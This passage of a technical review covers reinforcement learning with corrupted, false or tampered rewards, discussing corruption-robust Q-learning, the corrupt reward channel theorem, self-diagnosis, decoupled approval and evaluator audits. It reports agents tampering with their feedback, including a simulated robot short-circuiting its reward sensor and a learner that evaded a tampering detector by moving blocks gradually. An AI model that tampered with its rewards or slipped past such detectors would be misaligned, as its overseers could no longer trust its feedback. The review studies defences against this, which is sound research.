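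Correction is also less dependable when a task has several states. In the corridor example, overrating D inflated the value of entering the corridor. Entering it again doesn't correct that value unless the learner also tries D and receives an accurate reward.

Kumar and colleagues argue that learners often spend less time in the states where errors begin than in the states they spread to. Their example is a branching tree of seven states with rewards only at the bottom. Every attempt starts at the top, so the learner gets much more practice there than at any one of the bottom states. The value estimates for the bottom states are used as training targets for the states above, so their errors spread upwards. The critic also treats some states as alike, so training on a wrong target for one state can make correct values for other states wrong. Learning the bottom states first and working upwards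 avoids most of these errors.

"DisCor: Corrective Feedback in Reinforcement Learning via Distribution Correction" proves that in some tasks, the number of training rounds needed grows exponentially with the depth of the task, even if the learner has data on every action in every state. The paper's method, DisCor, gives more weight to experience whose targets are likely to be accurate. On several robot tasks, its reported final success rates were 50% higher than those of Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method.

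The later measurements are consistent with this account but don't test it directly. The critics in FLARE trained on experience from their own policies, but this didn't correct the size of the credit they assigned. Liu and colleagues found that actions were ranked least accurately far from the outcome, where values depend on many later estimates. Smaller differences between early actions could produce the same pattern.

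### When some of the rewards are false

False rewards add to these errors. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) studies an adversary that can, with a fixed probability ε below one half, replace each reward with any number. The learner stores the rewards for each action in each state, discards extreme values, and averages the rest. If the average is still implausibly large, the learner replaces it with zero.

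This method corrects each action's value using only that action's reports, but it could provide the reliable values for other actions that sharing needs. If an action's true reward doesn't vary, even taking the median of its reports works. For example, if D has 60 accurate reports of 0.2 and 40 false ones, the median is 0.2. A median wouldn't help in case 1, but that case can't occur under the model's assumption that the chance of corruption is the same for every action.

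The accuracy of the estimates depends on how often the learner tries its alternatives. Let λ be the long-run share of steps spent on the least-visited combination of state and action. Maity and Mitra's error bound has one part that shrinks as the number of steps grows and another, caused by false rewards, that doesn't. The second part is proportional to √ε / λ, so if the least-visited combination accounts for 1% of steps, √ε is multiplied by 100. They also prove that no method can avoid an error of order √ε in the worst case when rewards are noisy, but this limit doesn't depend on λ.

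*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) removes λ from the corruption term. The learner keeps its values fixed while it collects a batch of experience, then updates all of them once, using averages that limit the influence of extreme reports. These averages vary less than targets based on a single step. The method also tolerates some false observations of the next state.

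The table compares the two error bounds when only rewards are corrupted, leaving out constants, logarithms, the discount factor and the scale of the rewards.

| Source of error | Update after every step | Update after every batch |
|---|---|---|
| Limited data | 1 / (λ^1.5 × √T) | 1 / √(λT) |
| False rewards | √ε / λ | √ε |

When λ is 0.01, batching makes both terms 100 times smaller. But each batch must still include enough visits to every action in every state. If the learner never tries an action in some state during a batch, the method uses zero as the target for that action. With the recommended step size of about one half, missing A in a single batch would cut its estimate from 0.8 to 0.4, well below B's.

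The guarantee requires batches of at least 64/λ steps times a logarithmic factor. Maity and Mitra's simulated task has 100 states and 40 actions, so λ is at most 1/4,000 and a batch would need more than 256,000 steps. Their test of different batch lengths used batches of only 1,000 to 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show how the method performs under the conditions of the proof.

In practice, the tolerable share of false rewards is also lower than one half, at most about 8%. The step that discards extreme values uses an inflated corruption rate, at least 1.5 times the actual one, and implicitly requires this inflated rate to be no more than 1/8.

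The improvement also depends on the adversary being able to choose what false rewards to report but not when to report them. If it could choose when, it could corrupt every report on an action that the learner takes 1% of the time by falsifying only 1% of all rewards.

### How often to try the alternatives

A learner can identify bad actions long before it can rank the good ones, because actions that are closer in value take more tries to tell apart. Suppose the rewards in the four-action bandit are accurate but always 1 or 0, and that they average to each action's true value. The learner needs about 340 tries of B to estimate its value to within 0.05 about 95% of the time, and about 14 tries of C to estimate its value to within 0.25 equally often. If it picks at random 4% of the time and otherwise takes A, it tries each alternative in about 1% of steps, so it needs about 34,000 steps for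 B and 1,400 for C.

Because some actions get far more tries than others, the learner needs a margin of error for each action rather than a single score for the whole critic. The critic has ranked two actions correctly if their estimates differ by more than the sum of their margins. Suppose it values A at 0.8, give or take 0.1, and D at 0.2. The learner has good reason to doubt a teacher who prefers D if D's margin is 0.05, but the teacher could easily be right if the margin is 0.7 because the learner has hardly tried D. The best weight on a replacement value also depends on the size of its error, so a learner that underestimates these margins will overrule too much correct feedback.

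The learner should also keep trying actions whose estimated values a correction has lowered. If D is actually worth 0.9, a learner that always picks A loses 0.1 at every step and never gets the feedback to correct its estimate. If D is worth only 0.2, trying it in 1% of steps loses 0.6 per try, or an average of 0.006 per step. Where a single try could do serious harm, as with the toxic dose, it would be safer to test the action in a simulator.

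More tries help only if the new evidence is accurate. In case 1, the learner can't tell from more tries whether it has demoted the worst action or the best.

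## What feedback alone cannot settle, and what independent checks add

Most of the corrections so far rely on some information that is already known to be accurate. REPaIR and LUNAA have an accurate reward, and the learner in the drug example has accurate reports on three of the four doses. Often a learner has no such information, because the source of the suspect report also supplied all the others. A critic trained on those reports can only summarise them, so using its estimates to check them is circular.

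### Two worlds with the same reports

In case 1, the learner sees reports of 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and only the report on D is false. It would see the same four numbers if every report were accurate and D were the best action.

| | D's report is false | Every report is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| True value of D | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Best action | A | D |
| Loss from choosing A | 0 | 0.1 |
| Loss from choosing D | 0.6 | 0 |

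A rule that uses only the reports has the same input in both worlds, so it picks each action with the same probability in both. This is true whether the rule averages the reports, reverses them, fits a line to them or trains a neural network on them.

The learner can still limit its losses by picking A with probability 6/7 and D with probability 1/7, which loses about 0.09 on average in either world. It can also use a prior belief and pick A whenever it thinks the report on D has more than a 1 in 7 chance of being false. But both strategies depend on the reports on A, B and C being accurate, which the learner can't confirm from the reports alone.

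Case 3 is harder. The reports are 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, and either all of them are accurate or all of them are reversed. Each action's two possible values add up to 1, so whatever the learner picks is worth 0.5 on average across the two worlds. The best action is worth 0.8 in each, so the learner must lose at least 0.3 in one of them. Picking at random loses exactly 0.3 in both, and no rule has a better worst case. (The sign ambiguity in TriTrust-PBRL is the same problem with several teachers.)

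### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) turn this argument into a general theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Their model, the corrupt reward decision process, adds a corruption function to the usual states, actions and rewards. In each state, this function converts the true reward into the one the learner sees. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the corruption function returns the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is.

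The theorem is that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which the true reward is one minus the original and the corruption function reverses it again before the learner sees it, so both worlds produce the same observations. The robot's observations fit a world in which the shower's reward is false, but they also fit one in which the reward for cakes is false, so the robot can't tell from them whether to bake cakes instead.

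Everitt and colleagues show that assuming only a few states are corrupt does not guarantee that a learner will do well, even in an easy environment. In their example, the learner can reach any state and stay there as long as it likes, and half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of at least 0.5. The learner assigns a probability to every possible world and maximises the true reward it expects. If two of ten such states can be corrupt, it can lose 0.9 per step in the worst case. After visiting every state, it settles on the one that looks best given its beliefs. But its observations also fit a world in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest observed reward has the highest true reward.

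This is a worst-case result. A learner with roughly correct initial beliefs would do much better on average, but those beliefs must come from a source other than the feedback.

Choosing at random offers some protection without new evidence. In quantilisation, the learner picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its regret in the easy environment is at most about 0.06 per step. In case 1, picking at random among the three actions with reports of at least 0.7 loses 0.23 on average, compared with 0.6 for following the reports. If every report is accurate, the random choice loses 0.1 on average.

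However, the learner has to randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to the same corrupt state and one leads to a good state. A learner that picks an action at random ends up in the corrupt state 99% of the time, while one that picks a state at random ends up there half the time.

### Looking for corruption in the learner's own training

A learner also has a record of its own training, such as how fast its policy is changing and how uncertain it is about its choices. In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose using this record to judge feedback, which they call self-diagnosis. In the reinforcement learning version, the learner tracks how far its policy moves, how consistent its actions are and how much the randomness of its policy varies. It sorts recent measurements into clusters, uses the probability of belonging to the "stable"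 cluster as its trust in the experience, and multiplies each update by this trust.

When Zhang and colleagues corrupted the rewards for part of training, average trust fell and then levelled off, and it gradually recovered after accurate rewards returned. The learner had no labels showing which rewards were false, so the corruption must have left some trace in its training.

Training can look healthy while the policy gets worse. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated hopping robot with PPO for a million steps on accurate rewards, then subtracted 1 from every reward. The robot's true return fell by 30% to 42%, depending on how long the corruption lasted. The policy kept updating and showed no obvious instability.

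The likely reason is the same as in the CartPole experiments. According to *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, which uses the same simulator, the robot gets a bonus of 1 for every step it stays up. Subtracting 1 cancels that bonus, so falling loses the robot less reward.

In a second test, the researchers reversed the sign of each advantage with a fixed probability p. This multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2p, as with the error rates in reward correction. The table shows the change in true return after a million steps with these reversals.

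| Probability of reversal | Average advantage multiplied by | Hopping robot | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −21% | +15% |
| 0.5 | 0 | −84% | −44% |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | −98% | −98% |

Return collapsed when the updates pointed the wrong way on average, yet Zhang and colleagues again saw no numerical divergence. (They compared each result with the return just before the corruption, not with runs that continued on accurate rewards, so some of the smaller changes may have other causes.)

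They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a language model on worked solutions to mathematics problems. For questions about percentages, ratios and fractions, they made every final answer 25% too high. Training loss fell from 0.237 to 0.007 while accuracy on these questions fell from 67% to 6%, because the loss measured only how well the model had learned the answers it was given.

The two-world argument explains why self-diagnosis can't work in general. The learner's internal measurements depend only on the feedback it receives, what it observes of the environment and its own random choices. If these are the same in two worlds, the measurements are too, and the learner trusts the source equally in both. Self-diagnosis can help when corruption makes learning erratic, for example when a reliable source suddenly fails, but a change in the task may have the same effect. If a source gives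 consistently false feedback from the start, learning could be perfectly stable and the learner could trust the source fully.

The paper describing the method acknowledges that in some cases a learner can't recover without outside labels, and it doesn't claim that the method works against an adversary who adapts to it. Trust is never negative, so self-diagnosis can't reverse false feedback. It can only slow the learner's movement in the wrong direction.

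### Reports on other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner gets a report on a state only while it is in that state. If being there corrupts the report, no other report contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the learner can get reports on states it is not in. For example, the house robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

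They assume that at most q states corrupt the reports the learner receives there. It can then learn the true reward of every state if it can get reports on each one from either:

- a state that is known to be safe
- more than 2q different states.

With one corrupt state, three sources are enough, because at least two of them give the correct reward and the learner can take a majority vote. Two sources are enough if they agree, but if they disagree, the learner can't tell which is right.

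For example, suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the reports a learner receives there. If the learner receives a report only on the state it is in, it might see 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the learner instead receives reports on both states in each state, and both sets of reports give 0 for the first and 1 for the second, those must be the true rewards, because at least one set is uncorrupted.

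The theorem guarantees that the learner finds the true rewards in finite time, but this could take very long. With ten states, four actions and an average of up to five steps to get from one state to another, the proof's upper bound is about 20 billion steps. The bound assumes that the learner explores at random, so a better exploration strategy should need far fewer.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories about human behaviour, or occasional careful evaluations in a safe place such as a laboratory, could realistically meet these conditions. They are less optimistic about observing a person's actions, because these mainly provide information about nearby states.

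The guarantee requires the corruption to depend on where the learner is when it gets a report, not on what the report is about. A faulty sensor in one room fits this assumption, but a teacher who misjudges D everywhere does not, because reports on D from different states would all give the same wrong value.

### Judging one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to actions. The method addresses tampering, in which an agent interferes with its own feedback instead of doing its task. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, asks an evaluator about the other, and learns only from the evaluator's answer.

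Suppose working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback comes next. The learner picks each action half the time.

| Average feedback | On working | On tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator judges the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| The evaluator judges an independent action | 6 | 5 |

In the ordinary setup, only tampering receives the extra 10 points. In the decoupled setup, both actions receive them half the time, so working keeps its advantage of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that, for policy-gradient methods, the average update is the same as with uncorrupted approval. The corruption still makes the feedback noisier, since a single judgment on working is now either 1 or 11, so the learner may need many more judgments.

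The proof relies on two assumptions:

- The corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whichever action the learner asks about. If tampering replaced every judgment with a 10, the answers would contain no information.
- The evaluator knows the long-term consequences of each action, because the learner simply tries to maximise immediate approval.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and the agent can move them. The table shows how often each learner tampered and its average true return, based on two training runs for most methods.

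| Method | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning from decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learning from the true reward, without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

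Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval. A learner that maximises immediate approval gains nothing by setting up later opportunities to tamper, although in the experiments it still used the ones it came across. Decoupling then cut tampering by more than half with Q-learning and by two-thirds with policy gradients. The policy-gradient learner's increase in return was small compared with the variation between runs, which was up to 1 point.

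The detector's results show the risk of relying on detection alone. It caught all the tampering by an ordinary learner it hadn't seen before. But a learner trained with the detector in place learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval and sharing across actions both involve actions the learner didn't take, but only decoupled approval brings in new evidence. Sharing infers an action's value from feedback the learner already has, so it needs no extra evaluation but can't resolve the two-world problem. Decoupled approval takes up an evaluator's time and requires the evaluator to predict what an action would lead to. In these experiments, the evaluator was a critic trained on the true reward, and its approval for an action was the action's value minus the average value of all the actions. The evaluator therefore had the accurate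 action values that a learner with corrupted feedback lacks.

Decoupling fixes case 1 only if the false report is a side effect of taking D. If taking D disturbs a sensor and raises the next report by 0.7, decoupling stops that increase from favouring D over the other actions. If the evaluator overrates D, it still rates D at 0.9 whichever action the learner takes.

### Checking the evaluators

Another option is to check who gives accurate feedback. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* first shows that, without such checks, a learner that gets better at maximising feedback takes an inferior action almost every time if the average evaluator prefers it. Its true regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, and in case 1 would reach nearly 600,000 over a million steps.

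The paper's method, Epistemic Source Alignment, occasionally compares each evaluator's score with a fact the learner can verify, which the authors call an axiom. It then multiplies the evaluator's weight by:

exp(−η × |score − verified value|)

Here η controls how fast trust changes. The learner rescales the weights to add up to 1 before it averages the scores.

In one test, the learner moved around a grid with lava, whose true reward was −50, and a "candy" square, whose true reward was −0.1. Eighty percent of the evaluators reported −1 for lava and 10 for candy, so the average score for candy was 7.98. With η at 0.5, a single check on lava multiplies each liar's weight by exp(−24.5), which reduces the liars' combined weight from 80% to less than one ten-billionth. The learner then values candy correctly.

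The check covered only the lava square, so the method worked because the same evaluators lied about both lava and candy. If they had lied only about candy, they would have kept their weight.

Smaller biases take longer to detect. The method requires every honest evaluator to match the verified values better than every biased one, by some average margin. With a margin of 0.2, η = 0.5 and eight biased evaluators out of ten, the biased evaluators' combined weight falls below 1% of the honest evaluators' after about 60 checks, or about 600 steps if the learner checks 10% of them.

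The verified values can also contain errors. The paper proves that a biased evaluator who wants to keep their influence can't have an average bias more than twice the typical error in the checks. If that error is 0.1, the proof doesn't rule out a bias of 0.2, which is enough to reverse the order of A and B in the bandit.

The tests compared Epistemic Source Alignment with methods that rely on agreement between evaluators. In a bandit with ten evaluators, Dawid-Skene, a standard way to estimate reliability from agreement, worked well when 20% of the evaluators were biased but failed at 60%. Epistemic Source Alignment still worked at 80%, but at 100% it did no better than a plain average. According to the paper, all the trust weights then fall to zero, but the algorithm rescales them to add up to 1, so it always gives weight to at least one evaluator.

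In the hopping robot experiment, where 80% of evaluators penalised movement, the learner did about as well as one trained on the true reward. This result is harder to judge because the paper describes the check in one place as a test of forward progress and in another as the true reward itself, which would be a much stronger check.

### Evaluators who are biased in only some situations

Ghasemi and Crowley use occasional audits to decide when to trust each evaluator. They first argue that feedback alone isn't enough when biased evaluators may be the majority in some situations. Their proof uses two worlds with the same feedback but different best actions. An example with ten evaluators, two of them honest, shows a mistake in the printed proof.

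| | Action 1 is better | Action 2 is better |
|---|---|---|
| Honest evaluators | 2 prefer action 1 | 2 prefer action 2 |
| Biased evaluators, as printed | 8 prefer action 2 | 8 prefer action 2 |
| Total, as printed | 2 against 8 | 0 against 10 |
| Biased evaluators, corrected | 8 prefer action 2 | 2 prefer action 1 and 6 prefer action 2 |
| Total, corrected | 2 against 8 | 2 against 8 |

In the printed version, the biased evaluators prefer action 2 in both worlds. When action 2 is better, all the evaluators agree, so the learner can tell the worlds apart. The conclusion appears to hold if the biased evaluators split in the second world, as in the corrected rows. Both worlds then produce the same two-to-eight split, and a learner that doesn't know who is honest can't tell them apart. The same correction works whenever fewer than half of the evaluators are honest.

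Suppose the learner picks action 1 with probability x, and the better action is worth Δ more than the other. On average, the learner loses (1 − x)Δ in the first world, where action 1 is better, and xΔ in the second, where action 2 is better, so it must lose at least Δ/2 in one of them. Ghasemi and Crowley give a bound of Δ/4, which is correct but weaker than necessary.

The argument also depends on the learner not knowing how biased evaluators behave. If it knew that they were in the majority and always preferred the worse action, it could always identify the better action by choosing the one the minority preferred.

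In one method, the learner audits a small share of its actions. Each audit shows whether the action was good, and the learner compares the result with each evaluator's score. From these comparisons, it learns a separate trust model for each evaluator, which predicts how reliable that evaluator is in a given context. The learner then gives more weight to scores from the evaluators it trusts in the current context.

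The method has a separate reward model for each action, so feedback on A in one context affects reward estimates for A in other contexts but not estimates for B. Trust in an evaluator does carry over between actions. If an audit of A shows that an evaluator is unreliable in a certain context, the method also gives less weight to their scores for D in similar contexts. This helps if the evaluator is biased about both actions, but not if they are wrong only about D, as in case 1.

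Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret over T rounds is at most:

√(Tv / p) + d√T + εT

Here p is the share of rounds with an audit, d is the number of features that describe a context, and v measures how complicated the pattern of bias can be. The largest bias a trusted evaluator may have is ε. With a million rounds, 20 features, a simple bias pattern (v = 21), audits in 5% of rounds and ε = 0.01, the three terms are about 20,500, 20,000 and 10,000. Cutting audits to a quarter of that rate doubles the first term.

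The last term may be too small. It counts the remaining bias as corruption totaling εT, but the bounds for corrupted linear bandits described earlier multiply the total corruption by at least √d.

The main test had five actions and ten evaluators. Two were honest, three were honest in half of the contexts and reversed the rewards in the other half, and five always reported about 1. The audited learner's regret levelled off near 100, while a standard method and one that used the median score kept losing reward. Auditing fewer than about 1% of rounds wasn't enough to learn which evaluators to trust, and auditing more than about 5% added little.

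Calling 80% of these evaluators adversarial makes the problem sound harder than it was. The five who report 1 for everything raise every action's average equally, so they don't change which action has the highest average. If the three who lie in some contexts report 1 − R there, where R is the true reward, the average score is 0.5 + 0.5R where they are honest and 0.8 − 0.1R where they lie. The average therefore ranks actions correctly in half of the contexts and only slightly favours bad actions in the rest. Relying on the median is riskier, because half of the scores are always close to 1.

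Ghasemi and Crowley also don't show how much the evaluators' scores contributed once the learner had audits. They describe a comparison with a learner that uses only the audits, but report no result for it. Auditing 5% of 5,000 rounds gives about 250 audits, while the five reward models have 100 parameters in total, so the scores probably did help. The method also assumes that nobody can corrupt the audits.

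### Choosing what to audit

An audit is useful only if the probabilities of its results differ between the possible worlds. In case 1, A is worth 0.8 whether or not the report on D is false, so no number of audits of A can settle which action is best. Auditing D can settle it quickly. Suppose each audit returns 1 or 0 and the results average to the action's true value. The probability of a 0 is then 0.8 if the report is false and D is worth 0.2, and 0.1 if the report is true and D is worth 0.9. If both worlds seem equally likely at first, two results of 0 raise the probability that the report is false to 64/65, or about 98%.

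An experiment in *Stable but Wrong* shows how much the choice matters. Zhang and colleagues simulated a system that searches for the best experimental conditions by learning from its own earlier experiments. They selected 19 runs in which it had wrongly ranked a large, easily reached region above a small, remote one. Its earlier observations were accurate, but it had explored too little of the small region. The researchers then added new observations and retrained the model.

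| New observations | Runs corrected with 1 | With 2 | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random locations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near the small region | 13 | 16 | 19 | 19 |

They also built a twin of each environment, with the same earlier observations but a large region that really was better. The model starts with the same ranking in both, as in the two-world problem. New observations near the small region corrected the ranking where it was wrong and never reversed it where it was right. But the researchers knew in advance which ranking to test, and they don't offer a general way to find unknown errors.

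The values of other actions could help with that search even when they aren't reliable enough to correct the feedback. In the drug example, predicting each dose from the other three flagged dose 4, but couldn't show whether the report was false or the drug was toxic. A learner could treat the mismatch between prediction and report as a reason to audit dose 4, ideally in a laboratory rather than on a patient, and leave its estimate unchanged until the result is known. Where trying an action is safe, an audit may lose little reward. In case 1, taking D twice to audit it loses at most 1.2 in reward, the same as obeying the false report for two steps.
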